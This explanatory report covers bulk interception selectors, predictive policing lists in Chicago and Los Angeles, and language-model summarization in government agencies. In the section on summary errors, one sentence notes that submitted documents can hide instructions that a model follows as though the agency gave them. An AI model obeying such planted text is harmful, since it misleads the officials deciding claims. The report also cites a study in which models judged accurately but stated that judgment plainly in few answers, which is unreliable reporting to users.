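Errors in filtering out German traffic are hard to count at this scale. Electrospaces' *Bulk interception by Germany's BND* (2020), a post on a specialist blog, says that the BND could technically copy 1.2 trillion connections a day at DE-CIX, the large internet exchange in Frankfurt, and estimates that the filter would get 2 to 4 billion of them wrong. At a 2% error rate, the number would be 24 billion, so the estimate looks about ten times too low. Most of these connections would not be messages, since opening one web page can involve dozens of connections,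 and the BND uses further criteria to catch some of the mistakes.

The government told the court that analysts found only about one missed German communication a day. However, analysts can find such mistakes only among communications that matched a search term. This is another instance of the selective labels problem, and the court noted that the overall error rate was unknown.

### Selectors tied to a person and complex queries

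One of GCHQ's main processing systems uses what the Intelligence and Security Committee calls "specific simple selectors", which are identifiers of a known target. Another uses "much more complicated criteria with three or four elements", according to the committee's report, as quoted by the blog ediovision (2018). A hypothetical query might pick out messages sent from one region, in a certain language, with a particular encryption program attached.

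A simple selector, such as an email address, can catch people the service has never heard of. The BND's system kept every communication that was sent to or from a listed address or contained it. If the BND listed the address of a company it suspected of selling missile parts, the system would store an email from an engineer in another country asking the company for a price on ordinary pumps. It would also store an email in which her colleague forwarded the address to a friend.

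About 90% of the BND's search terms were identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. The rest described content, such as the names of chemicals used in weapons of mass destruction. According to the government, only about 5% of the terms were meant to gather information on individuals in order to take measures against them. For the others, the BND sometimes did not know who was using an identifier.

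A complex query works more like the criteria in airline screening, because it can find people nobody was looking for, and it has the same difficulty with rare targets. A service can narrow the query to collect fewer irrelevant messages, but it may then miss a target.

### Why the list is where the decision is made

The choice of link determines whose traffic is in the pool. It matters, as the choice of neighbourhood did in SyRI, but nobody decides anything about a particular person at that point. Apart from the removal of German traffic, the first step that separates one person's messages from another's is the automatic comparison with the selectors. The human decision therefore comes earlier, when someone at the service approves a selector.

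Analysts can drop a message that should not have matched a search term, but they cannot recover one that failed to match, because the system has deleted its content. The intelligence service can add a new search term, but it will apply only to later messages. Tax officials, by contrast, can usually go back to a false return they missed.

For targeted interception of a named suspect in the United Kingdom, British law required a minister to sign a warrant with a schedule listing every selector. Adding a selector required a formal amendment. The nine bodies allowed to use these warrants obtained 2,757 new ones in 2013. Bulk warrants instead covered communications links and broad purposes, and GCHQ chose the selectors itself.

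The argument applies to the content of messages but not to traffic data, the record of who contacted whom, when and by what means. The BND stored all the traffic data that remained after filtering, without using selectors, and could keep them for up to six months. Each day it stored a quantity several orders of magnitude larger than the 270,000 communications. A service can use such records to identify a person's contacts and then add them to its list of selectors.

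### The agencies' case that unread data intrudes little

The British government told the Intelligence and Security Committee that its agencies may need to sift "haystack" sources to find new threats, without looking at most of the material collected. A government that intervened in the Swedish case before the European Court of Human Rights argued that it was wrong to assume bulk interception intrudes more on an individual than a targeted wiretap does. It reasoned that a service that taps a suspect's phone is likely to analyse almost everything the suspect says, but never analyses most of what it intercepts in bulk.

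This is convincing in the case of someone whose message a computer deletes after comparing it with the list. No official learns anything about that person, and none can look the message up later. It is less convincing in the case of the engineer who asked about pumps, or of people whose traffic data are stored for months.

The small share of links that GCHQ taps is weaker evidence of restraint. The committee cited it in concluding that GCHQ does not conduct blanket interception, and the law and policy site Just Security called that conclusion one of the problematic parts of the committee's report. GCHQ chooses links for the intelligence value of their traffic, so a small percentage of them may carry a large share of the communications from a region that interests it. The committee accepted that the volume of communications was still extremely large and that "bulk" was the right word.

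### What the Strasbourg court required

On 25 May 2021 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the British and Swedish systems. Campaign groups had challenged both under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right that the Dutch judges had applied to SyRI. In the British case, the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the judges divided bulk interception into four stages:

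1. The service intercepts communications and initially keeps them.
2. It applies selectors to them.
3. Analysts examine what the selectors have found.
4. The service keeps and uses the results, and may share them with others.

Article 8 applies at every stage of bulk interception, and the intrusion grows with each one. The judges partly accepted the agencies' argument, since they did not consider interception followed by immediate deletion a particularly serious intrusion. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021), a critical commentary, pointed out that officials' access to the data no longer counted as "a separate and further interference". A court that treats officials' reading of the data as a later stage of the same intrusion can more easily accept that reading if the safeguards are good overall.

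The European Court of Human Rights required safeguards throughout the interception process, including several for selectors. A body independent of the executive, which need not be a court, must authorise the interception beforehand and must know its purpose. Because the selectors determine what analysts can examine, the authorisation must at least identify the types or categories to be used. For a "strong" selector, one linked to an identifiable individual, the agency must justify each use in writing, and someone must check that justification internally before the search begins.

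The rules are stricter for journalists. An agency needs approval from a judge or another independent body to use a selector it knows is connected to a journalist, because the court considered this comparable to searching a journalist's home or workplace (Voorhoof, 2021, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*).

The United Kingdom lacked all three general safeguards for selectors and authorisation: independent authorisation of warrants, categories of selectors in warrant applications, and prior internal approval for selectors linked to individuals. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation, but by 12 votes to 5 it accepted the rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign agencies, according to its press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021).

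Sweden already had a Foreign Intelligence Court that approved interception in advance. The European Court of Human Rights still ruled against Sweden by 15 votes to 2, partly because nothing required the country to consider people's privacy before passing intelligence to foreign partners. Separately, the European court observed that the Swedish judges might struggle to assess proportionality when a request listed only categories of selectors, or several thousand selectors.

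The main weakness of the ruling is that an outside body may approve a category such as "email addresses of suspected arms dealers" without learning whose addresses the agency means, while the person who checks each address works for the agency. Governments defend this division on practical grounds. One argument made to the European Court of Human Rights was that hostile actors change their devices and digital identities so quickly that an agency that had to wait for a judge each time could lose them.

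Outside review could probably go further. If the BND's list contained 100,000 terms, the 5% aimed at individuals would number 5,000. Reviewing each for an hour would take 5,000 hours, about three people's work for a year. A longer list or frequent changes to it would add to the work. The agency could begin urgent searches at once and have them reviewed afterwards.

Lawyers disagreed about who had won. Julian Milford, a barrister, explained that states kept wide discretion over the type of interception they use but have less over the safeguards, which the court will judge by eight criteria (Milford, 2021). Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother’s Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) agreed with critics who saw the two judgments as a "grand normalization of mass surveillance". Both descriptions are fair, because the court made agencies follow stricter procedures while confirming that they may intercept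 in bulk.

### Search terms from the NSA and the German judgment

A service may also search for someone else's targets. Between 2004 and 2013 the BND worked with the American National Security Agency (NSA) on satellite interception at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, and ran search terms that the NSA supplied. In 2015 it emerged that some of these terms targeted European governments and companies. Electrospaces blames years of negligence for what Germans came to call the selector affair. A parliamentary committee of inquiry, set up in 2014 to investigate American spying, soon turned to the BND. In response to the committee's findings, the German parliament passed a law in 2016 that expressly allowed the BND to use partners' search terms.

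Partners supplied 50% to 60% of the terms in use when the Constitutional Court examined the system. Software checked each one, for instance for links to Germany or conflicts with German interests, and the BND did not use terms whose function it did not understand. Staff also checked about 300 terms a month by hand. At that rate, checking every partner term once would have taken about 14 years, even if the list had only 100,000 terms and partners supplied half.

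Reporters Without Borders and several journalists challenged the 2016 law. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020), the German Federal Constitutional Court held that German fundamental rights also protect foreigners abroad from BND surveillance, and that the law was unconstitutional. The court did not forbid bulk interception as such, but it held that if the BND uses a partner's search terms and automatically sends back the matches, it must thoroughly check both.

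The court also required two kinds of oversight. A body similar to a court must be able to make final decisions on the key steps, and another must make random checks of the whole process on its own initiative. Neither may be refused access to information because a foreign service wants it kept secret. This had happened under the old rules, according to the data protection commissioner and the former head of the existing oversight body. The judges let the old law stand until the end of 2021. Its replacement created an Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022.

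The German rules are more useful than the Strasbourg ones against an affair like Bad Aibling. A general authorisation that allowed "email addresses" as a category would have covered an NSA search term aimed at a European ministry. A reviewer who could examine the term itself could have stopped it.

### Later rulings and laws

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has replaced the British bulk interception law that the Strasbourg court examined. It requires a judicial commissioner to approve a minister's decision to issue a bulk warrant. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the US Congress passed in 2008, divided the task in a similar way. A court reviewed the general rules for choosing foreign targets, and intelligence staff chose the individual selectors.

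Independent authorisation does not by itself make bulk interception compatible with fundamental rights. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Bulk interception of cross-border communication is not compatible with fundamental rights* (2025) summarises a November 2025 ruling on a case brought by the association Digitale Gesellschaft, several journalists, a lawyer and others. Although a court already approved Swiss radio and cable interception in advance, the judges found that the law did not ensure that the intelligence service processed only relevant and accurate data. They also found that the law failed to protect journalists' sources and lawyers' conversations with clients, and provided too little supervision and no effective remedy afterwards.

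The judges said that interception should in principle stop, but gave parliament five years to correct the law because parliament was already revising it and the intelligence was important. Until then, the service may keep searching cross-border traffic under rules the court has found unlawful, unless the Federal Supreme Court decides otherwise on appeal.

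## Lists of people to watch: Chicago and Los Angeles

A police list of people to watch may have no fixed consequence, unlike a list of email selectors, which causes a system to store the messages that match. In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department put 426 residents on a list, mainly because a statistical model linked them to murder victims, and let its district commanders decide what to do about them. Los Angeles police had begun ranking people with a points formula in 2011 and circulated bulletins with their names and photographs. Both departments have since dropped these programmes.

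### Chicago's first list

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model behind Chicago's Strategic Subject List. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated its first version for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. That version estimated a person's risk of being murdered by counting their first-degree and second-degree links to murder victims, using joint arrests as links. For example, if police arrested Adam and Ben together for trespassing and later arrested Ben and Carl together, Adam's murder would give Ben a first-degree link to a murder victim and Carl a second-degree link, even if neither had done anything violent.

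The model added up these links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. Each further link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before, so some people with many links were given odds thousands of times those of the general public. The designers capped the score at "500+" because such figures probably owed more to the shape of the model's risk curve than to real risk.

Chicago's police department planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of its 22 districts and everyone who scored 500 or more. In practice, its operations centre also used police intelligence to choose among high scorers, and some districts had so few high scorers that people with lower scores filled the remaining places.

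Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. The RAND team interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and observed 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answer for crime in their areas. Nobody mentioned the list in 33 presentations, and in six someone mentioned it without discussing it. In the other nine, senior officers gave some direction, which could include finding ways to detain people on the list for longer instead of arresting them for minor offences. Most commanders told officers to contact people on the list, either by visiting them at home or by approaching any they noticed. Only one district had a formal programme, in which the commander and a non-profit organisation visited people to warn them that they were at risk.

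### What RAND found

The department would not let the researchers choose at random who went on the list, so they built a comparison group. They took 17,754 people who had at least one link to a murder victim but were not on the list, and gave more weight to those who resembled the 426 people on the list in age, sex, race, arrest history and risk score. They then followed both groups for a year.

| Outcome within a year | Likelihood for people on the list (1 = same as comparison group) | Statistically significant? |
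|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Any arrest | 1.22 | No |
| At least one police contact card | 1.48 | Yes |

The list did not measurably protect anyone. Murders in the city fell by about four a month after it was introduced, but the researchers found similar falls when they repeated the analysis as if the list had started in any of the previous six months, so the decline had begun earlier. Only three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago that year were on the list. CEBCP's *Individuals*, a catalogue of policing studies, rates the evaluation as rigorous and classifies its result as no evidence of effect.

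The figure for shooting arrests needs more caution, because only nine people on the list were arrested for a shooting, compared with five in the matched group. The police told the researchers that when a shooting occurred, they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. This fits the finding that the extra police contact did not account for the extra arrests. But the operations centre had used its own intelligence to select people, so it may have listed some whom officers already suspected for reasons missing from the researchers' data. The researchers said that their method could reduce this kind of bias but not eliminate it.

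If the police explanation is right, officers used a prediction that someone might be murdered as a reason to suspect that person of a shooting. This could happen without an order because officers had a list of names, no defined task and open cases to solve. The arrests may still have been justified, and the researchers thought the list might have helped to identify more perpetrators, but that was not the purpose of the pilot.

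### From 426 names to nearly 400,000 scores

Later versions predicted whether someone would be a victim or an offender in a shooting within the next 18 months, without saying which. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, a public data file from 2017, describes a scale from 0 to 500 and eight inputs:

- age at the latest arrest
- the number of times the person had been the victim of a shooting, and of an aggravated battery or assault
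- prior arrests for violent offences, drugs and unlawful use of a weapon
- gang affiliation
- the trend in the person's recent criminal activity

The inputs did not include race or sex, but the list of inputs may be incomplete. View From The Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook* cites an interview in which Miles Wernick, the model's lead designer, described a second step that adjusted scores for a person's associates. That is how a young man never arrested for violence or gun possession could score 500.

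Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, analysed the file for the research group Upturn and found that age alone accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores. The police said that people came to their attention at 250 or above, but this cut-off did little to set priorities, because 287,404 of the 398,684 people in the file (72%) had scores over 250. That is roughly 24 people for each of the department's approximately 12,000 officers.

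The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that the model scored everyone police had arrested at least once in the previous four years. This could include someone arrested for speeding, but it excluded gunshot victims with no arrests, because the department had no identifying number for people it had never arrested. The exclusion was a serious gap in a programme meant to find potential victims.

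All police staff could see the scores on an internal dashboard. From March 2015 officers also mentioned them in arrest reports, which some outside agencies could read. The department used the scores in several programmes. In the Custom Notification Program, police, social workers and community leaders visited people to warn them and offer help. Another programme singled out repeat offenders for tougher prosecution, and commanders may have used the score as one of ten criteria. Under the department's rules, a person who had received a custom notification could also face harsher charges after a later arrest, even if they had no previous convictions.

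### What Chicago's inspector general found

By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, but the department had not updated any scores since August 2016 and did not replace them until January 2019. For almost two and a half years, a person's score stayed the same whether they had kept out of trouble or been arrested again. People whose first arrest came after the last update had no score. The data also contained crimes dated after the supposed offender's death, though such errors affected a small percentage of people.

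Staff misread what a score meant. About 16% of the people scored were confirmed gang members, but one district commander estimated that about 95% were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said they all were. An officer who believed this would see a score as evidence of gang membership, even though for many people it mostly reflected their young age. The only training material for commanders described an older version of the model, and two commanders knew of no formal training.

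The inspector general also objected that the model treated an arrest as proof of a crime. If police arrested a man for assault and the prosecutor dropped the case, the arrest could still raise his score, which could bring more police attention and so more arrests.

Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. The sixth version replaced scores with risk tiers and stopped using drug arrests and gang affiliation. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, after spending $3.8 million in federal grants. It had never obtained the model from the institute, so it could not have continued the programme alone.

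### Points and bulletins in Los Angeles

LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, had a part that directed patrols to high-crime zones and a part that tracked people. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) sets out the original formula for the second part, the Chronic Offender Program:

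- 5 points for gang membership
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for any prior arrest with a handgun
- 5 points for any violent crime on the person's record
- 1 point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years

In 2017 the department replaced the points for handguns and violent crime with 5 points for each violent crime arrest and 5 for each incident involving a gun, both within the past two years. Under the original formula, a man with one robbery arrest and one handgun arrest, both ten years old, would have scored 10 on these two items, the same as a man with three recent arrests for robbery with a handgun. Under the new formula, the first man would score 0 and the second 30.

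The last item counted "quality" contacts with the police. Staff told the inspector general that these were contacts whose written record involved a gun, but no document defined the term. If officers interpreted it loosely, every stop of a person on the list would help to keep that person there.

Analysts read arrest reports, investigation reports and officers' interview cards each day, looking for mentions of violence or guns. They used Palantir's software to help calculate points for the people they picked out, and each police area using LASER had to list at least its 12 highest scorers. As with councils that work down a ranked list of Housing Benefit claims, selection depended on rank, so a quiet area would have to name people whom a busier one would ignore. The inspector general recommended dropping the fixed minimum.

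The software then produced a bulletin on each person, with a photograph, address, arrest history, vehicles and recent police contacts. Officers could see the bulletins at roll call and on the computers in their cars. The approved template stated that the person "is not wanted at this time" and that the bulletin alone could not justify a stop or an arrest. But one area's bulletins told officers to stop the person, and later versions told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". This reversed the normal order, in which an officer sees something suspicious and then stops someone.

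### What the Los Angeles review found

The department's database listed 637 people, 234 of them marked as active. Of the 637, 112 had no points, apparently because some areas chose people on the recommendation of detectives or patrol officers. Only 255 people had detailed points, and 44% of these had no more than one arrest for a violent crime. Some areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. When the inspector general asked for the bulletins on 101 active people, the department could not supply 42.

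What happened to people on the list depended on where they lived. Of the eight areas the inspector general visited, four sent letters telling people that the police had noticed their repeated arrests and explaining where to get help. Two did nothing further about the people they had listed, and another told patrol officers to try to contact the people on its list every day.

The evidence of harm is limited. Nearly 30% of the people in the database had no recorded follow-up, and officers failed to find the person in about 70% of attempted parole or probation checks. The inspector general could connect only one complaint and one use of force to the programme, but about half of the entries did not show whether LASER had prompted the activity, so the programme's share of the stops and arrests is unknown. Latino and Black people made up 84% of active cases and 83% of arrests for serious violent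 crime, which suggests that the list reproduced the pattern of arrests. This comparison does not show whether the arrests were fair.

The police suspended the programme in August 2018 and, according to Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program* (2019), cancelled it in April 2019.

### The case for the lists

Police chiefs argued that a small number of people cause most of the gun violence, so resources should go to them. DNAinfo (2017) reported that Chicago's superintendent, Eddie Johnson, said of the violence, "We know who's driving it", and pointed to the list. Later versions of the list may have been much better than the first at finding these people. The Illinois Institute of Technology said that 29% of its top 400 were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Posadas cites a New York Times analysis in which the 1,400 highest scorers were involved in less than 20%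 of the city's gun violence in 2016. Most of the violence therefore did not involve them, but they were about 0.35% of the people scored, so even a share well below 20% would be a strong concentration.

City officials also presented the list as a way to connect people with social services, according to Chicago magazine. As Saunders and colleagues point out, a wrong flag matters less if it leads only to a cheap and harmless offer, but Chicago's score could also lead to tougher prosecution. Police reportedly made some 1,400 custom notification visits between 2013 and 2016, which could have reached at most 0.5% of the people scoring over 250, so most people with high scores never got the offer of help.

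The designers of LASER compared their programme to laser surgery, which removes a tumour and leaves the surrounding tissue alone. They reported that murders in the first area to use it fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, and that serious violent crime fell there but did not fall significantly in 18 other areas. The inspector general knew of no later study. The area had both extra patrols and the list of people to watch, so the list's effect cannot be separated from that of the patrols. CBS News reported that after the critical review, the city's police chief, Michel Moore, still maintained that "data-driven strategies improve policing".

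### Predicting offenders now

In Britain, the Ministry of Justice has been studying how to predict who will kill. Documents obtained by the civil liberties group Statewatch describe a Homicide Prediction Project run with the Home Office and the police forces of London and Greater Manchester, using data from the ministry, the police and the national police computer. Statewatch said the data covered between 100,000 and 500,000 people. The documents also appear to cover mental health, addiction and disability. When The Guardian reported the project in April 2025, the ministry said it was for research only, according to Engadget's *UK is going full Minority Report with 'murder prediction' research*. It said the project used existing data on convicted offenders to understand which people on probation might commit serious violence, and promised to publish a report.

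Other British plans are closer to operational use. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* reports that the head of the College of Policing has proposed using predictive tools to find the 1,000 men who pose the greatest danger to women and girls. The Ministry of Justice also plans a system that would alert schools, health services, police and social workers to children at risk of offending, so they could help earlier (Key4biz's *UK, l'AI per prevedere e prevenire la criminalità minorile*). The same alert would go to both people who offer help and people who make arrests, as it did in Chicago. An expert panel will advise on the ethical and legal questions.

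The European Union's AI Act has banned some of these systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The article allows AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

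Software that helped detectives sort suspects whom witnesses had placed at a shooting could therefore be lawful. Searching a list of high scorers for suspects starts from the score instead of the evidence, and an EU police force that relied only on such scores would probably break the rule. A force could argue that Chicago's score mainly predicted victims and that the article does not mention predicting victims, but the score also covered offenders. LASER is a harder case because it added up points, which may amount to only applying rules written by people, and the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that does only that.

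The word "solely" leaves the largest gap in the ban. A tool that combines profiling with other evidence is not banned, although the Act classes it as high-risk and imposes duties such as human oversight. It is unclear how much an officer must add to a score before the assessment no longer rests solely on profiling. The Act does not bind Britain. Even in an EU country, a project like the ministry's might fall outside the ban until officials began to use its predictions, because the Act exempts AI developed and used only for scientific research.

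## Summaries and triage by language models

A risk score influences which file an official opens, and a language model can influence what the official learns from that file by summarizing it. Language models are programs that produce text by predicting likely next words, and most can summarize a long document on request. Public agencies have begun to give officials these summaries. They also use the models for triage, which means sorting incoming items by who, if anyone, will read them.

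In the United Kingdom, the Home Office has a tool that summarizes asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the staff who decide claims. The official still makes the decision, the third of the four stages described earlier, but starts from a summary that the software wrote.

### From the file to the reader

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a file is too long, the software cuts it or leaves out some of the documents. Developers also write the model's instructions, called a prompt, which set out what matters. The model returns a summary or a label, and the official reads it and chooses whether to open the original.

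A legal opinion on the asylum tools, reported by the immigration law site EIN, stresses that they "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider". A search tool would instead take the official to a page of the file. An official who relies on the new text misses anything excluded by cuts to the file or by the prompt.

A contract review at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows how much these two early steps can settle. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all the department's roughly 76,000 contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, wrote a program that used a language model to label contracts "munchable" if the VA could cancel them. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and published an analysis of it that year.

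The program sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. The model first extracted details such as the contract's value, then judged whether the contract was munchable. The prompt included an instruction to spare direct patient care but did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits". The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It entered "not found" in every field for one contract but still labeled it munchable, on the assumption that it covered administrative support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients.

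So a lack of information could count against a contract. ProPublica also found that the prompt included clarifications made in response to contracts the model had failed to flag, but none in response to contracts it had wrongly flagged.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and Lavingia gave VA employees a list with these at the top. He said no contract ended without human review, and the VA said its staff review contracts several times before cancelling any. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device, but this does not prove the VA cancelled them because of the tool's label. ProPublica reported that Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts in all, and two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

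### Errors in the summary

Suppose an asylum applicant tells her interviewer that police arrested two members of her party branch in March and held her overnight in May, and that she has had panic attacks since. The overnight detention comes up on page 43 of the transcript. A summary of the interview could go wrong in several ways.

| Failure | What happens to her account |
|---|---|
| Omission | The summary covers the arrests in March but not her own detention |
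| Overgeneralising | It states that police arrest members of her party, though she spoke of two people |
| Changed emphasis | It mentions "health concerns" where a man's summary would mention panic attacks |
| Invented detail | It states that police beat her, which she never said |
| Text cut off | The software stops at page 40, so the model never receives page 43 |

A submitted document can also contain hidden instructions that a model follows as if they came from the agency.

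Omissions seem to be the most common failure. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors tried a tool that summarises patients' notes and commented on 147 summaries. Reviewers of the comments found 46 complaints about missing information, 27 about technical limits (mainly the number of tokens) and 5 about invented or incorrect information. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 of 2023 and could handle 8,192 tokens for the notes and the summary together. One doctor reported that it had covered just two notes.

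Newer models accept far longer files, so much less of each file has to be cut, but their summaries still leave things out. *Gavel* (2026) tested 12 models on summaries of long legal cases, using checklists of what a summary should contain. For ten of them, precision (how much of what the summary included was right) was at least ten points higher than recall (how much of what it should have included was there). Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 66.6 and a recall of 55.3. Even models built for very long documents scored 4 to 11 points lower on the longest cases than on short ones.

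Better language models have reduced invented statements more than omissions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers about research papers with those of experts. Over 75 question instances, it recorded 67 omissions for GPT-5 and 68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no invented or distorted statements for either. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026) used software to search for facts missing from summaries of 25 hospital admissions, and clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary.

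A careful reader can check an invented diagnosis against the file, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar difficulty in language models used to grade clinical notes, which could verify statements in a note but tended to overlook what was missing. They did much better when the software first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. The researchers sell evaluation tools and recommend their own method, though they have released their prompts and results.

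### Broader claims and shifted emphasis

A summary can include the right fact and still make it sound more general or more certain than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested this on 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broader if it dropped a quantity ("75% of patients"), changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into advice.

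Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt asked the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The same request reduced the number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 31 to 24, so careful prompting can help, but an agency has to test it on its own model. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by experts for a medical journal's digest. The researchers did not check whether the broader conclusions were false. Some changes of tense are harmless, but an official deciding a claim needs to know whether something happened once or happens regularly.

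All ten models date from before the middle of 2025, but a test of current models found a related problem. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but in its ordinary answers it said so plainly only 8% of the time. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between judgment and answer. Building a fixed-form answer from the model's judgment and separate checks of the cited papers raised Astra's 8% to 95%. An agency might likewise get more reliable results by asking a model a set of narrow questions about a file than by asking it for a summary.

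Changes of emphasis are harder to notice because each summary can look fair by itself. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, detected them by comparing pairs of summaries. He took descriptions from a London council of the care needs of 617 older people, made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped, and had four models summarise both versions. The two versions were otherwise the same, so differences between their summaries came from the model.

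Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Google's Gemma used words about physical health 15,065 times for men and 14,391 for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women. In one pair of summaries, a man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while an otherwise identical woman had "subsequent health complications". A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented ones across all four models, so Gemma was mostly omitting women's conditions rather than adding men's.

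The average difference in words about physical health is small, about 5%. Individuals could still be harmed, because councils allocate care by need and the woman with "complications" may appear to need less. Rickman did not test whether care workers would decide differently, and he used small models and texts of no more than 500 words. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found similar shifts in summaries of people's life stories. Models emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women, and larger models were not necessarily better.

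### The asylum pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on two eight-week trials of the summarisation tool in 2024. Officials who had a summary logged 334 cases, and a comparison group logged 95. Those with summaries got through the transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. A companion tool that searches and summarises information on applicants' home countries saved 37 minutes a case. All the times are self-reported.

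Before officials saw any summaries, technical specialists checked them against the transcripts and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Sampled decisions were of similar quality in both groups, but this result applies only to summaries that had passed the check. The 23 minutes do not include the specialists' time.

Of the 26 officials who answered a survey, 77% said that a summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some officials said this was why they saved little time. It also means that officials have to search the whole transcript to check a statement.

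None of the officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but they may be wrong. In the experiment described in *First Impressions* (2026), people ranked AI summaries as less influential than user reviews, but the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them that way.

Sara Alsherif of the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, wrote in *Saving time, risking lives* (2026) that the Home Office would roll out the tool in January 2026. When an MP asked that April how the department was monitoring its early use, the minister, Alex Norris, replied that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, a page from the university SOAS for a public discussion, notes that applicants do not learn when the Home Office has used these tools in their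 cases. They therefore have no reason to ask what a summary left out.

### Consultation replies, tips and conference papers

Asylum officials can go back to the transcript in every case, but going back to every reply is less realistic when thousands of people answer a public consultation on a change in the law. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes Consult, a tool from the UK government's Incubator for AI that finds themes in the replies to each question and assigns each reply to them.

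Its first live use was a Scottish consultation on lip fillers and other non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Experts refined the themes and reviewed the responses by hand. UKAuthority reported that they agreed with the tool in most cases and that the differences hardly affected the ranking of the themes.

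Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports that the tool had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.76. The tool would get this score if it and the experts each assigned 1,000 themes and agreed on 760, so that it missed 240 of the experts' choices. The evaluation found the tool's score close to the performance of human reviewers, who also disagree about themes.

The stable ranking is reassuring if the government wants to know which concerns are most common. But a consultation can also raise something no official had thought of. If one clinic reported a rare complication, its reply could go unnoticed under a broad theme such as "safety" without affecting the ranking. The incubator planned to use Consult on larger consultations without officials reviewing every reply, though they could search and filter them.

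US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a language model to sort tips submitted online. The tool has operated since May 2025, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory. The model writes a short summary of each tip and recommends a category from a fixed list, and an analyst sees the summary before the details. Palantir supplies the system, which uses commercial models with no extra training on the agency's data.

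The summary is in English whatever the language of the tip, and analysts can click to translate a longer account. An analyst who cannot read the original therefore depends on software for both the summary and the translation. If someone wrote that a neighbour "might" be employing people illegally and the summary dropped the "might", the analyst would start with a firmer accusation than the person had made.

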